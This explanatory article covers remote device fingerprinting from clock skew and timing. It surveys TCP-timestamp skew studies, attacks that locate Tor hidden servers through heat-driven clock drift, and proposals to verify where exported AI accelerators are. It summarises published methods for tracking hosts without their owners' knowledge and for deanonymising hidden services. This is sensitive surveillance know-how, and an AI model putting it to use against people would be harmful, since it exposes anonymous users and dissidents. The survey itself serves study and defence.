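# Remote hardware fingerprinting from clock skew and timing behaviour

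## What a remote hardware fingerprint is, and what an accelerator check would ask of it

A remote hardware fingerprint is a set of measurements that lets a distant party recognise a device without relying on a stored key or a serial number. Most of the measurements concern timing: how fast the device's clock runs, how long a calculation takes, and in what order the parts of a chip finish a shared task. They can identify a device because no two clocks or chips are exactly alike, and some of the differences affect the timing of the messages the device sends. Researchers used the method on ordinary internet computers in 2005, and by 2026 they were trying it on AI accelerators, the data-centre chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

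The *verifier* measures the device from a distance and judges its identity, while the *holder* has the device in hand and controls its software. The verifier could be a website that tracks its visitors, or a government office that wants to know whether an exported chip is still in the country named on the export papers. Asking the device for its name would give either of them poor evidence, because people can alter or duplicate names and labels, as Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting*.

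### Why two devices of one model keep different time

Most digital devices keep time with a quartz oscillator, in which a circuit makes a sliver of crystal vibrate at a steady frequency. The frequency depends on the crystal's thickness and the angle at which it was cut. Neither is perfect, so each crystal runs slightly fast or slow. Temperature also shifts the frequency, and so does age, though much more slowly.

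*Clock skew* is the constant rate at which one clock gains or loses time against another. Engineers state it in parts per million (ppm), and 1 ppm is one microsecond per second. A clock that runs 50 ppm fast therefore gains, in an hour of 3,600 seconds,

50 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 s = 0.18 s,

or 180 milliseconds, which comes to about 4.3 seconds a day. Resetting the clock cancels the error that has built up and leaves the rate alone (software that continuously steers a clock against a time server is another matter). Skew is always a relation between two clocks. If the verifier's own clock is 10 ppm off, every skew it measures is off by the same 10 ppm, which does no harm as long as it keeps using that clock.

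*Jitter*, the short-term random variation in when an event happens or a message arrives, makes skew hard to measure. A message that crosses the internet may arrive a few milliseconds early or late. A skew of 50 ppm amounts to only 50 microseconds after one second, which is too small to detect amid the jitter, but after an hour it amounts to 180 milliseconds, which is much larger than the jitter. So the verifier collects many timestamps, plots the device's clock against its own and reads the skew from the slope of the line. Even a long measurement can't tell every computer apart, though. Suppose that the clocks of a million computers are spread evenly between 50 ppm slow and 50 ppm fast, and that the verifier can measure each to about 1 ppm. Then there are only about a hundred distinguishable values, and about ten thousand computers share each one.

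Chips vary too, because a transistor's speed depends on dimensions so small that a few atoms make a difference. Some transistors on any chip therefore switch faster than others. Much of this variation is hidden because designers leave enough time between clock ticks for the slower transistors to finish, so a simple instruction takes the same number of ticks on every working copy of a processor. The variation shows where clock ticks alone don't determine the timing, for instance where parts of a chip that run on separate clocks exchange data, or where a chip adjusts its own speed according to heat and power draw.

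Manufacturers also disable parts of a chip. A large GPU consists mainly of repeated processing blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and some of them are often defective. The manufacturer disables those, plus a few good ones so that every chip of a model has the same number. The full design behind Nvidia's H100 has 144 SMs, and its main server version ships with 132 of them in use. The twelve disabled SMs can differ from one H100 to the next. The distances between the working blocks and the shared memory then differ too, so a request from a given block may take a few ticks longer on one chip than on another of the same model. The pattern of disabled blocks does not change with temperature, as a crystal's frequency does, but two chips can share the same pattern.

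### Which device, or which kind of device

*Model identification* means telling what type of device is answering, and *individual identification* means telling that device apart from others of the same model. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues call the individual level probably the most challenging, because the devices have identical hardware and software by design and the verifier can use only small manufacturing differences. Different models are designed to differ in memory, number of blocks and arithmetic speed. Success at model identification is therefore weak evidence of success at individual identification. For example, a test that never confuses an H100 with an older GPU may be unable to tell two H100s apart.

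Both tasks need reference fingerprints to compare with. Recording these before a device is checked is called *registration*. Model identification may need only a few known specimens, but individual identification requires every device to be registered. For exported chips, this has to happen before the sale, while someone the verifier trusts still has them.

A verifier can use registered fingerprints to identify an unknown device from the whole register, or to check a device's claim that it is, say, number 4,071. Experimenters usually report results for the first use, as *re-identification accuracy*, the share of new fingerprints that they matched to the right registered device. The figure means nothing without its *base rate*, the accuracy that guessing alone would reach. An accuracy of 60% is strong among twenty devices, where a random guess is right 5% of the time, but close to worthless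 between two, where it is right 50% of the time. An uneven pool raises the base rate further. If nine in ten devices are the same model, guessing that model every time is 90% accurate.

When a verifier checks a claimed identity, the key error rate is the *false match rate*, the chance that a different device passes as the one claimed. A rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable for a single check, but searching a register of 100,000 devices with the same test would produce about a hundred wrong matches along with the right one. The verifier can require a closer match, but will then reject the genuine device whenever its measurements are noisy. The rate also assumes that the impostor is chosen at random. A holder with 5,000 spare chips of the same model could instead compare each with the registered chip in private and present one of the about five that pass.

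### An indifferent holder and a deceiving one

Most people whose devices have a timing fingerprint don't know it and do nothing about it. To identify such a device, a verifier only needs its fingerprint to stay the same between measurements and to differ from those of other devices. An experiment on unmodified machines can establish both.

Tests on honest devices cannot establish whether a fingerprinting method works when the holder wants it to give the wrong answer. A deceptive holder can rewrite timestamps, add delays, or replay an earlier answer. They can also run an *emulator* (software that imitates a piece of hardware) or present a *substitute* (real hardware, of the same or another model, in place of the registered device). *Spoofing* is deliberately producing measurements that pass for another device's. A method may separate a thousand honest devices without error and still be easy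 to spoof.

The holder of a GPU starts from a strong position. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. They mainly study how hard a GPU is working rather than which GPU it is, but they concentrate on the setting relevant here, where the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU's firmware. They present their timing measurements for that setting as heuristic indicators and claim no proof against an adversary.

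The usual defence against recorded answers is a *challenge*, an unpredictable input from the verifier on which the right answer depends. If a device holds a secret key, it can sign any number the verifier chooses, and the verifier can check the signature by calculation. But the verifier can't calculate the right answer for a fingerprint of an individual chip. It has to record the chip's answers to a stock of challenges at registration, keep those challenges secret and avoid using one twice.

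A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit whose answers to challenges depend on manufacturing variation. Designers intend these answers to be impractical to copy, although attackers have trained models that predict the answers of some PUFs. A timing fingerprint that varies with the challenge is an attempt to get such answers from an ordinary chip without a special circuit.

### The accelerator problem

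The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, but chips sold legally to other countries have repeatedly ended up there, as a Reuters explainer in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes. Measuring delay might show where a chip is a year after its sale, which the exporter's paperwork cannot do.

Brass and Aarne examined such a check in a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. As Tee and Happel (2026) summarise it in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip, times the response and uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance. If the response takes time *t*, of which the chip spends *p* computing its answer, the distance is at most *c*(*t* − *p*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A response after 10 milliseconds,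 with negligible computing time, puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. (Light travels at about two thirds of its full speed in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km, but a careful verifier allows for a faster link.) Each server's limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must lie where the circles from several servers overlap.

A holder can make a chip seem farther away by answering late, but cannot make it seem nearer. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, and light takes about 25 milliseconds to make the return trip, so no chip in Shanghai can answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. A congested network will sometimes make a chip fail even when it is where its holder says it is, and the verifier then has to repeat the check. The computing time *p* is a more serious problem, because each millisecond the verifier allows beyond what the chip needs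 lets the chip be another 150 km away and still pass.

A location check based on response delay bounds the position of whichever device answers, which may not be the registered chip. A smuggler could move that chip elsewhere and leave a decoy in the approved data centre. If the decoy has to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for its reply, the extra distance adds to the measured delay, but a decoy that can answer by itself passes the check.

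At present, a cryptographic key stored in the chip ties the answer to the chip. Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, uses such a key. According to Nvidia, a program on the host computer collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which are signed using the GPU's own certificates, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Nvidia offers this signed check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. A valid signature proves that the signer has the key, but Tee and Happel warn that an owner with laboratory equipment might extract it. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia puts advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protections.

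As of early December 2026, US law did not yet require chips to prove their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification for covered chips; the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lengthens this to a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The same report says the bill would also allow facility inspections and company attestations in place of location signals, so the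 act would not require anyone to measure a chip's response time. In early December Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that lawmakers had cleared the act for the final version of the annual defence bill, which both chambers had yet to pass. Meanwhile, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would itself require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it said already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The software uses communications latency, among other data, to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), though Nvidia's own technical introduction does not mention this.

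Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint. The fingerprint must distinguish one physical chip from many thousands of the same model, and it must hold up against the chip's owner, who can study the chip for months and profits from a false answer. It must stay the same after the chip has been moved, restarted or run hot. The chip must also produce it in a known and steady time, because any uncertainty in that time becomes uncertainty about the chip's distance. Nobody without the chip should be able to compute the fingerprint within that time.

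Identifying the accelerator's model would be useful even if the rest proved too difficult. Suppose a holder has extracted the keys of a hundred accelerators and shipped the chips abroad. If the verifier can tell what model is answering, the holder can't use an emulator or a cheap gaming card and has to keep a real accelerator on the site. One might be enough, though, because it could use the hundred keys to answer for each missing chip in turn, unless the verifier challenged all hundred at the same moment and made each challenge heavy enough to occupy a whole chip.

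## Internet hosts identified by the drift of their TCP timestamps

A distant party can measure a computer's clock skew without the owner's help if the computer puts clock readings in the packets it sends. *Remote physical device fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and claffy, 2005) found such readings in TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A 1992 standard lets both sides of a TCP connection stamp every packet with a 32-bit number from a clock, so they can measure the round-trip time.

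The standard requires TCP timestamps to come from a clock that is "at least approximately proportional to real time", with ticks between 1 ms and 1 second long, but the clock doesn't have to show the correct time. Common Linux systems of the time used 10 ms ticks, and Windows XP used 100 ms ticks. Most systems restarted the count from zero at every reboot, which didn't change the clock's rate.

Anyone on the packets' route can collect the timestamps, including the website at the other end, the internet provider and the operator of a backbone link, and the device can't detect this. Windows 2000 and XP left timestamps out of the connections they opened, but Kohno and colleagues found that if the server put a timestamp in its first reply, in breach of the standard, Windows added timestamps to all its later packets. This method worked on computers behind home routers and firewalls, which an outsider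 normally can't contact first.

### Fitting a line above the points

Suppose that packet *i* arrives when the verifier's clock reads *t*ᵢ, that it carries the timestamp *T*ᵢ, and that the device's clock should tick *Hz* times a second. Subtracting the first packet's readings gives the time elapsed on each clock, and the difference between the two is how far the device has pulled ahead:

- *x*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ − *t*₁ (elapsed time on the verifier's clock)
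- *w*ᵢ = (*T*ᵢ − *T*₁) / *Hz* (elapsed time on the device's clock)
- *y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ (the device's lead)

If every packet arrived instantly, the points (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) would lie on a straight line whose slope is the skew.

Network delay pushes the points down from this line. The device writes the timestamp before the packet leaves, and the verifier reads its own clock when the packet arrives. If the packet spends an extra 5 ms in a queue, *x*ᵢ grows by 5 ms while *w*ᵢ stays the same, so *y*ᵢ falls by 5 ms. No packet arrives before it was sent, so a packet's own delay can't push its point up. Coarse ticks also push points down, because a clock that ticks every 10 ms can show a time that is up to 10 ms old. A slow first packet raises all the later points by the same amount, which moves the line but doesn't tilt it. The plot is therefore a band of points, and the packets with the least delay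 form its upper edge.

An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the band and tilts whenever the typical delay changes. If the delay grew steadily by 10 ms over an hour, the line would be wrong by nearly 3 ppm. Kohno and colleagues instead fitted a line αx + β along the upper edge, with a method that Moon, Skelly and Towsley had developed for removing skew from measurements of network delay. It is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For *n* packets:

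minimise (1/*n*) Σ (α*x*ᵢ + β − *y*ᵢ)

subject to α*x*ᵢ + β ≥ *y*ᵢ for every packet *i*.

The constraints keep the line on or above every point, and the minimisation lowers it until it touches at least two points. Its slope α is the estimate of the skew. For example, if a clock runs 50 ppm fast and four packets arrive at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 seconds with extra delays of 0, 20, 5 and 0 ms, their leads are 0, 30, 95 and 150 ms. Without the delays, the leads would be 0, 50, 100 and 150 ms. The lowest line on or above all four points touches the first and the last, so its slope is 150 ms in 3,000 s, or exactly 50 ppm. A regression line through the same points gives 51.5 ppm.

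### How long a measurement takes

The two packets that the line touches rarely have exactly equal delays. Polčák and Franková (2015), in *Clock-Skew-Based Computer Identification*, derived the resulting error. If the two delays differ by Δε and the packets arrive Δt apart, the estimate is wrong by Δε/Δt. With 1 ms of delay noise, a skew of 1 ppm therefore needs

Δt = 1 ms ÷ (1 µs per second) = 1,000 s,

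or about 17 minutes, to grow as large as the noise. An accuracy of 0.1 ppm would take nearly three hours. If the verifier happens to catch two packets whose delays agree to within 0.1 ms, 100 seconds is enough for 1 ppm.

Extra packets improve the odds of catching such a pair, but the two must still be far enough apart in time. In *Experience with heterogenous clock skew based device fingerprinting*, Sharma, Hussain and Saran (2012) concluded from a network of 212 devices that a stable estimate takes at least 70 packets. In *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, Polčák and Franková (2014) objected that a computer uploading a large file over a gigabit link sends 70 packets in under a millisecond. Even a clock with a skew of 100 ppm drifts by only 86 nanoseconds in that time, far less than one tick.

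They tested this on a recording of more than five hours between two computers, thinned to one packet every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 60 seconds. The four densest versions came within 1 ppm of the final estimate, −30.2 ppm, after about two minutes. The other three took four to six minutes, although the sparsest had only a sixtieth as many packets as the densest. By the error formula, reaching 1 ppm in two minutes means the best packets' delays were within about 0.12 ms of each other, so the network was quiet.

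### One room, one laptop and many observers

Kohno and colleagues measured 69 apparently identical Windows XP computers in a student laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, to see how stable and distinctive clock skew is. For 38 days, a computer elsewhere on campus opened and closed connections to each machine at random intervals of up to five minutes, collecting about 48 timestamped packets an hour.

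Kohno and colleagues measured clock skews from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm among 69 machines in one room. When they estimated each machine's skew separately for every full day, its highest and lowest values differed by 0.71 ppm on average and by 5.32 ppm in the worst case. The range across machines was therefore much wider than the typical variation of a single machine. Even so, if the skews were spread evenly over that range, about 84 of the 2,346 possible pairs of machines would lie within 1 ppm of each other. The researchers report that they could easily tell some of the machines apart, but not others.

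To see whether the network affected the measured clock skew, they carried one laptop to homes, university networks and a public library in San Diego, and to a house in Connecticut, connecting it by cable, Wi-Fi and a dial-up modem. Nine measurements between July and October 2004 fell between −57.57 and −58.24 ppm, a spread of 0.67 ppm. They also measured the laptop from several places at once, using PlanetLab, a set of research computers around the world. Observers in North America, Europe and Singapore agreed to within 0.56 ppm. Only an observer in India, with a round trip of over 300 ms, was further off, at −59.60 ppm.

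Kohno and colleagues also used the laptop to test network time synchronisation, in which a computer regularly corrects its clock against a time server. They measured the TCP clock as before, and read the system clock, the one the user sees, by sending the laptop a diagnostic message requesting its time. The table gives the skews they found, in ppm.

| Operating system | Time server | TCP clock | System clock |
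|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Linux 9.0 | not used | −58.20 | −58.16 |
| Red Hat Linux 9.0 | used | −58.16 | −0.14 |
| Windows XP | not used | −85.20 | −85.42 |
| Windows XP | used | −84.54 | 1.69 |

Synchronisation removed nearly all the skew from a computer's system clock but did not affect its TCP clock, so in 2005 a computer with a synchronised system clock was as easy to fingerprint as one without.

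The table also shows that the fingerprint depends on the operating system as well as the hardware, which is a weakness because an owner can change it by installing another system. The same laptop had a skew of −58 ppm under Linux and −85 ppm under Windows, probably because each system makes its own estimate of the crystal's frequency when it starts. Under Windows, unplugging the laptop also changed the skew. Temperature changed it by no more than a fraction of a ppm in these trials, but the researchers didn't study this rigorously. Later work on hidden servers made use of this effect.

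### About six bits

Kohno and colleagues expressed the value of a skew measurement as *entropy*, the average number of bits of information it yields about which device is answering. One bit halves the number of candidates, so six bits leave one candidate in 64. If a share *p*ₖ of all devices falls into group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

They estimated the shares from a two-hour recording of traffic on a major American backbone link in April 2004. They measured each source's skew over the first hour, the second hour and the whole recording, and called a source stable if the three values agreed to within 1 ppm. They put stable sources into groups 1 ppm wide and all the others into a single group. When they included sources with few packets, 8,225 of 18,335 were stable and the entropy was 4.87 bits. When they included only the busiest sources, 1,009 of 1,489 were stable and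 the entropy rose to 6.41 bits. They concluded that a passive observer could learn at least six bits.

Six bits would narrow a million computers to about 15,600 candidates. Some of those bits may reflect the software rather than the individual machine, because the sources ran different operating systems, and changing the operating system alone shifted the laptop's skew by 27 ppm.

The few bits of information in a clock skew are more useful in combination with other evidence. The researchers recorded traffic on the backbone link twice, eight days apart, replaced the addresses in the earlier recording with pseudonyms, and tried to match them to the real addresses in the later one. TCP timestamps that start from zero at boot show how long a computer has been running, so they first paired sources whose running times differed by eight days and that agreed on two other details of their packets.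 Of the resulting 4,613 pairs, 58% were correct. They then dropped the pairs whose skews differed by more than 3 ppm and used the skews to refine the running times. Of the 2,170 pairs that remained, 88% were correct, but the number of correct matches fell from 2,660 to 1,902.

Clock skew is better evidence that two devices are different than that they are the same. Two skew measurements that differ by 40 ppm are very unlikely to come from the same undisturbed clock, but measurements that agree to within 1 ppm could come from any of thousands of machines. Kohno and colleagues therefore expected the method to help investigators most in arguing that a device was *not* involved in a recorded event, and they stressed that skew does not uniquely identify a device.

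### Two hundred hosts with one clock

The experiment closest to the problem of emulators used honeyd, a program that makes one computer look like a network to attract and study intruders. Kohno and colleagues set it up to imitate 100 Linux and 100 Windows XP computers. Two standard tools for recognising operating systems could not distinguish the imitations from real machines.

The clocks of the 200 hosts showed that they were not separate real machines. Their TCP clocks all had a skew of about zero, and their system clocks all had about the same positive skew. Small irregularities in the Windows hosts' readings also rose and fell together, which had not happened among the 69 real machines in the laboratory. A verifier needs no registered fingerprints for this test, because it only checks whether supposedly separate devices have suspiciously similar clocks.

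Kohno and colleagues reported their finding to honeyd's author, who changed the next version to give each imitated host a random TCP skew. This removed the most obvious sign that the hosts were imitated. The new version was still detectable because its system clocks remained closely synchronised and ran too fast by several orders of magnitude. The author could presumably have corrected those as well. Other researchers have since shown that a device can imitate the skew of another specific device.

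Virtual machines run complete operating systems side by side on one computer. The researchers ran five copies of Linux under VMware Workstation. The copies' clocks had skews of more than 400 ppm, and their rates kept changing. The copies could be recognised as virtual machines because their clocks behaved unlike any real desktop computer's, rather than because the clocks matched each other.

The holder in Section 1, who has one accelerator and a hundred extracted keys, would be in much the same position as someone running honeyd. If all hundred supposed devices drifted at the same rate, the verifier would have reason to suspect a single machine. But different rates would prove little, since the holder can give each supposed device its own skew.

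### Skews crowded near zero

Later studies confirmed that the measurement works but cast doubt on how many devices it can tell apart. Polčák, Jirásek and Matoušek (2014), in *Comment on "Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting"*, validated the original method with their own measuring tool, but found that it no longer worked on Linux computers synchronised to a time server. Linux had changed so that the time server's corrections also applied to the TCP clock.

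Polčák and Franková recorded such a correction from outside the computer. On a Linux machine, they ran a program that compared the clock with a time server every hour. Without correction, the clock had a skew of about −354 ppm. It ran at about +146 ppm while the system made up the lost time, then returned to −354 ppm. A verifier who measured for an hour without noticing the change would get a skew that matched neither rate. With continuous synchronisation, the average skew stays close to zero and looks like that of every other synchronised computer.

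They then measured a working network, the link between their faculty at Brno University of Technology and the rest of the university. It carried traffic from laboratory computers, staff machines, phones and servers, and from outside computers that exchanged data with them. On one weekday afternoon they estimated skews for 646 addresses. Up to 223 of these (34.5%) had skews within 1 ppm of zero and could not be told apart. A skew in this group rules out only two thirds of the addresses and so provides about 1.5 bits of information, far below the six-bit average from 2005.

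Synchronisation explains only part of the crowding. When Polčák and Franková set aside the synchronised computers, most of the remaining skews were still fairly close to zero. They linked this to an observation in *Clock Skew Based Remote Device Fingerprinting Demystified* (Lanze, Panchenko and Braatz, 2012), a study of Wi-Fi access points. Manufacturers try to make clocks accurate, and the more accurate the clocks are, the less their skews differ. Almost all the skews that made sense fell between −50 and 100 ppm.

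The evidence on this second point is mixed. Sharma's team told Polčák and Franková that they had not seen such crowding among their 212 devices. The Brno measurements also come from a single university and leave out Windows computers, which didn't send timestamps by default. The severity of the crowding elsewhere may depend on the mix of machines. The problem of synchronised computers is less likely to be specific to Brno, because any network that keeps its clocks correct will have them.

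The 2005 method of measuring clock skew from far away still works, and it remains useful for small numbers of machines that nobody is synchronising or disguising. It can also help to rule a device out. Polčák and Franková suggest that if a known skew appears at none of a network's addresses, this is weak evidence that the computer is absent, provided its user can't alter the clock. But skew alone is not enough to recognise one computer among several hundred. In their 2015 paper, which used 24,071 skew measurements to analyse accuracy, Polčák and Franková concluded that the precision was too low even for a network of moderate size.

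That paper also shows that the clock corrections that spoil the fingerprint can help link the IPv4 and IPv6 addresses of the many computers that have both. When a time server corrects such a computer's clock, the skew changes at both addresses at the same moment, so a verifier who watches for long enough can tell that they currently belong to one machine. The changes don't help anyone recognise that machine later.

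### Which systems expose their clocks

In 2015 Polčák and Franková found that Linux, FreeBSD, Mac OS X and iOS included TCP timestamps by default, while Windows 8.1 and a pre-release version of Windows 10 did not. Time-server corrections altered the timestamps on Linux and FreeBSD. The TCP clocks on Apple's devices appeared to be wrong by hundreds or thousands of ppm and changed rate without warning. The researchers had examined at least five Apple devices for their 2014 paper, varying the processor load and installing updates, but never found the cause. None of the common systems in their survey therefore gave a passive observer a dependable TCP skew once the system's clock was synchronised.

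These defaults are more than ten years old and later releases may differ, so a verifier would have to test each version it encounters. Even when timestamps are present, they may not reveal the clock's skew. Starting each connection's timestamps from a random number hides how long the computer has been running but doesn't change the slope of the line, which gives the skew. Multiplying the timestamps by a random factor chosen at boot, one of the defences that Kohno and colleagues proposed, would hide the slope.

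Removing the timestamps eliminates the main source of the signal, but clock skew can sometimes still be measured. Some computers send packets at regular intervals set by an internal clock. A Fourier transform, which finds regular rhythms in a series of events, can recover that clock's rate from the packets' arrival times alone. For one machine on the backbone link, Kohno and colleagues found a rhythm of 25.00439 per second instead of the intended 25. This implies a skew of 175.6 ppm, close to the 175.2 ppm measured from the same machine's TCP timestamps. They had not automated the procedure, and it works only on devices that send packets at regular intervals.

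A script on a web page can also send readings of the system clock. Polčák and Franková used this method to get normal skews from Apple devices, but the system clock changes whenever a time server corrects it or the user adjusts it.

All these methods work poorly on data-centre servers, because professional administrators usually keep the clocks synchronised. Even a clear skew would identify only the host computer, which produces the timestamps, while an export check needs to identify the accelerator. A holder can unplug the accelerator and ship it abroad while leaving the host in place.

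## Hidden Tor servers identified by heat-driven clock drift

A computer's clock skew changes slightly with its workload, because computation produces heat, which shifts the frequency of the clock's crystal. Murdoch's *Hot or Not* (2006) used this effect to look for Tor servers whose owners wanted to keep their addresses secret.

The servers used Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through several randomly chosen relays in layers of encryption. Since 2004, Tor has let people run a *hidden service*, such as a website, under a pseudonym. Murdoch counted around 80 publicly advertised hidden services, including dissident news sites. An attacker can often reach the computer behind a hidden service both through Tor, using its pseudonym, and directly, at its public internet address, but doesn't know which address belongs to which pseudonym.

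In an earlier attack, Murdoch and George Danezis sent bursts of traffic through Tor and watched which relays slowed down. As a defence, they considered reserving a fixed share of a machine's capacity for each connection, so that no connection could slow another. But when a connection leaves its share unused, the processor does less work and cools, which changes the speed of the machine's clock. The attacker can therefore download heavily from the hidden service for a while, stop, and check which candidate address's clock changes speed at the same times. The attacker needs a list of candidates, which Murdoch assumed would number a few thousand at most, but doesn't need to control any relay or see other people's traffic.

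### Separating the effect of heat from the ordinary skew

Murdoch split the skew into a constant part, *s*₀, and a part that changes with time, *s*(*u*). After *t* seconds, the device's measured lead over the verifier's clock is

lead = *s*₀*t* + ∫₀ᵗ *s*(*u*) d*u* − *c*/*h* − *d*.

The last two terms are noise. The network delay is *d*, and the rounding error is *c*/*h*, where *h* is the number of clock ticks per second and *c* is the fraction of a tick period elapsed since the last tick.

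He first fitted a line above all the points, as Kohno and colleagues had done, and subtracted it to remove the constant part of the skew. He then cut the remaining curve into short pieces and fitted a line above each. The slopes of these lines show how the skew changed over time.

### Two hours of downloads, two hours of rest

The experiment used four computers. The first was the hidden server, which had a temperature sensor and offered a 10 MB file. The second ran a whole private Tor network. The third downloaded the file through that network for two hours, making up to ten requests at once, and then stopped for two hours. Meanwhile, the fourth asked the server directly for a TCP timestamp every one to two seconds.

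The downloads warmed the server by only 1 to 1.5 °C, mostly, Murdoch suspected, because of Tor's encryption work. On a PC with a 400 MHz Pentium II processor, the changing part of the skew ranged from −0.06 to 0.25 ppm, and on a 1.2 GHz Athlon it ranged from −0.11 to 0.22 ppm. These changes are tiny beside the machines' constant skews of 180 and 95 ppm. But a shift of 0.3 ppm that lasts two hours moves the clock by

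0.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 7,200 s = 2.2 ms,

which is enough to see with timestamps that tick every millisecond.

The Pentium's clock sped up as it warmed, which Murdoch had not expected. He suggested that its crystal had either a different temperature curve or a circuit that overcorrected for temperature. An attacker therefore can't assume that a busy machine's clock will slow down and has to look for any change that follows the load.

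Load might also have affected the timestamps in some way other than through heat, such as through the operating system's scheduling. To check this, Murdoch heated a PC from outside, again alternating two hours on with two hours off. The PC's temperature changed by 3 °C, and a second computer could detect the resulting changes in its clock skew, so heat alone was enough to produce the effect.

### From a visible effect to an identification

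To find a hidden server among thousands of candidates, an attacker would switch the downloads on and off in a random sequence and look for that sequence in each candidate's skew. If each switch carries one bit, an unrelated machine matches *n* bits by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 4,000 candidates and 20 bits, the expected number of false matches is 4,000/2²⁰, or about 0.004. Murdoch estimated by eye that the method could carry 2 to 8 bits an hour, so 20 bits would take 2.5 to 10 hours.

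Murdoch didn't carry out this last step. He measured a server he already knew, using downloads that followed a regular pattern and changed once every two hours. His private network also made the test easier, since public hidden services were slow and unreliable at the time. In a message to a Tor mailing list, *Revealing tor hidden services by their clock skew*, Murdoch (2006) warned that real use would be "more messy" and that other known attacks would probably work better. His paper is good evidence that load shifts a clock measurably, but weaker evidence that anyone could have used this shift to unmask a server on the public network.

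### Probes timed to the clock's ticks

Rounding was a large source of noise in these measurements, especially with slow-ticking clocks. Web servers give the time in their replies only in whole seconds, so the rounding error can reach a full second. These timestamps would be valuable to an attacker because Tor passes them through but strips out TCP timestamps.

A timestamp taken just after a tick has almost no rounding error. Zander and Murdoch (2008), in *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, therefore timed their requests to arrive at that moment. The attacker can't see the ticks directly, but knows how many should pass between two requests. If the timestamps show one tick fewer than expected, the latest request arrived just before a tick, and if they show one more, it arrived just after.

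The program sends the next request slightly later in the first case and slightly earlier in the second. It halves the adjustment whenever a request crosses the tick and increases it by 50% otherwise. The program locked on to the ticks in about a minute and a half on a local network and two and a half minutes through Tor.

Zander and Murdoch judged the accuracy of both kinds of sampling against a reference measurement with timestamps precise to a microsecond. The table shows the noise they found.

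| Connection | Clock | Requests at random times | Requests timed to ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local network | TCP, 1,000 ticks a second | up to 1 ms | mostly within 0.1 ms |
| England to Australia | TCP, 1,000 ticks a second | up to 1 ms | mostly within 0.25 ms |
| Private Tor network | Web server, 1 tick a second | up to 1 s | mostly within about 0.1 s |

Their skew estimates were up to 100 times more accurate for slow-ticking clocks and up to 10 times more accurate for fast-ticking ones. Timing the requests removes the rounding error but not the network jitter, so the gain was greatest on the local network.

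They then tried to identify a hidden server among 19 candidates in a private Tor network. The network ran mostly on PlanetLab computers, which made it more realistic than the one used in 2006. They measured the server's skew through Tor from its web timestamps, measured each candidate's directly from TCP timestamps, and compared how the skews changed over about ten hours. The right candidate became the best match after 139 minutes with timed requests and after 287 minutes with random ones. Both figures include 90 minutes before the first estimate was available, so the comparison took 49 minutes with timed requests and 197 with random ones. Even with timed requests, one wrong candidate remained a fairly close match.

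In this test, Zander and Murdoch relied on natural changes in room temperature, which differ from place to place, rather than putting extra load on the server. Each of the two papers tested one half of the attack. The 2006 experiment produced a shift by loading a known machine, while the 2008 experiment used natural shifts to pick a machine out of a group.

The constant part of the skew was quicker to measure. Measuring it through Tor to within 0.5 ppm took 23 minutes with timed requests and 102 minutes with random ones. But it could not identify this server, because the server's web and TCP timestamps came from software clocks with different constant skews. The two clocks still sped up and slowed down together.

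Murdoch had also suggested that daily temperature changes might show where a server is. The warmest time of day would indicate its longitude, and the change in day length over several months would indicate its latitude. Zander and Murdoch saw the server's clock follow the temperature down at night and up in the morning, but they didn't try to calculate a location from it. In an air-conditioned data centre, the daily cycle would be weaker, and changes in workload could hide it.

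### What temperature does to a stored fingerprint

A verifier may register a device's skew at one temperature and check it at another. In Murdoch's load tests, skew changed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 ppm per °C. If that rate held over a wider range, the skew of a server running 15 °C hotter than at registration would be off by 3 to 4.5 ppm. The relationship is not linear, so the error could be larger or smaller. Temperature also affects clocks in devices other than PCs. In *Toward Clock Skew Based Wireless Sensor Node Services*, Uddin and Castelluccia (2010) found distinct skews in small wireless sensors and noted that a clock's frequency depends on temperature and humidity.

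If skews are spread evenly over 100 ppm, allowing for heat by widening the matching band from 1 ppm to 5 ppm reduces the number of distinguishable groups from 100 to 20, and the information from 6.6 bits to 4.3. A verifier could instead record the skew at several temperatures and correct for the difference, but it would then need to know the device's current temperature, and whoever holds the device controls that reading.

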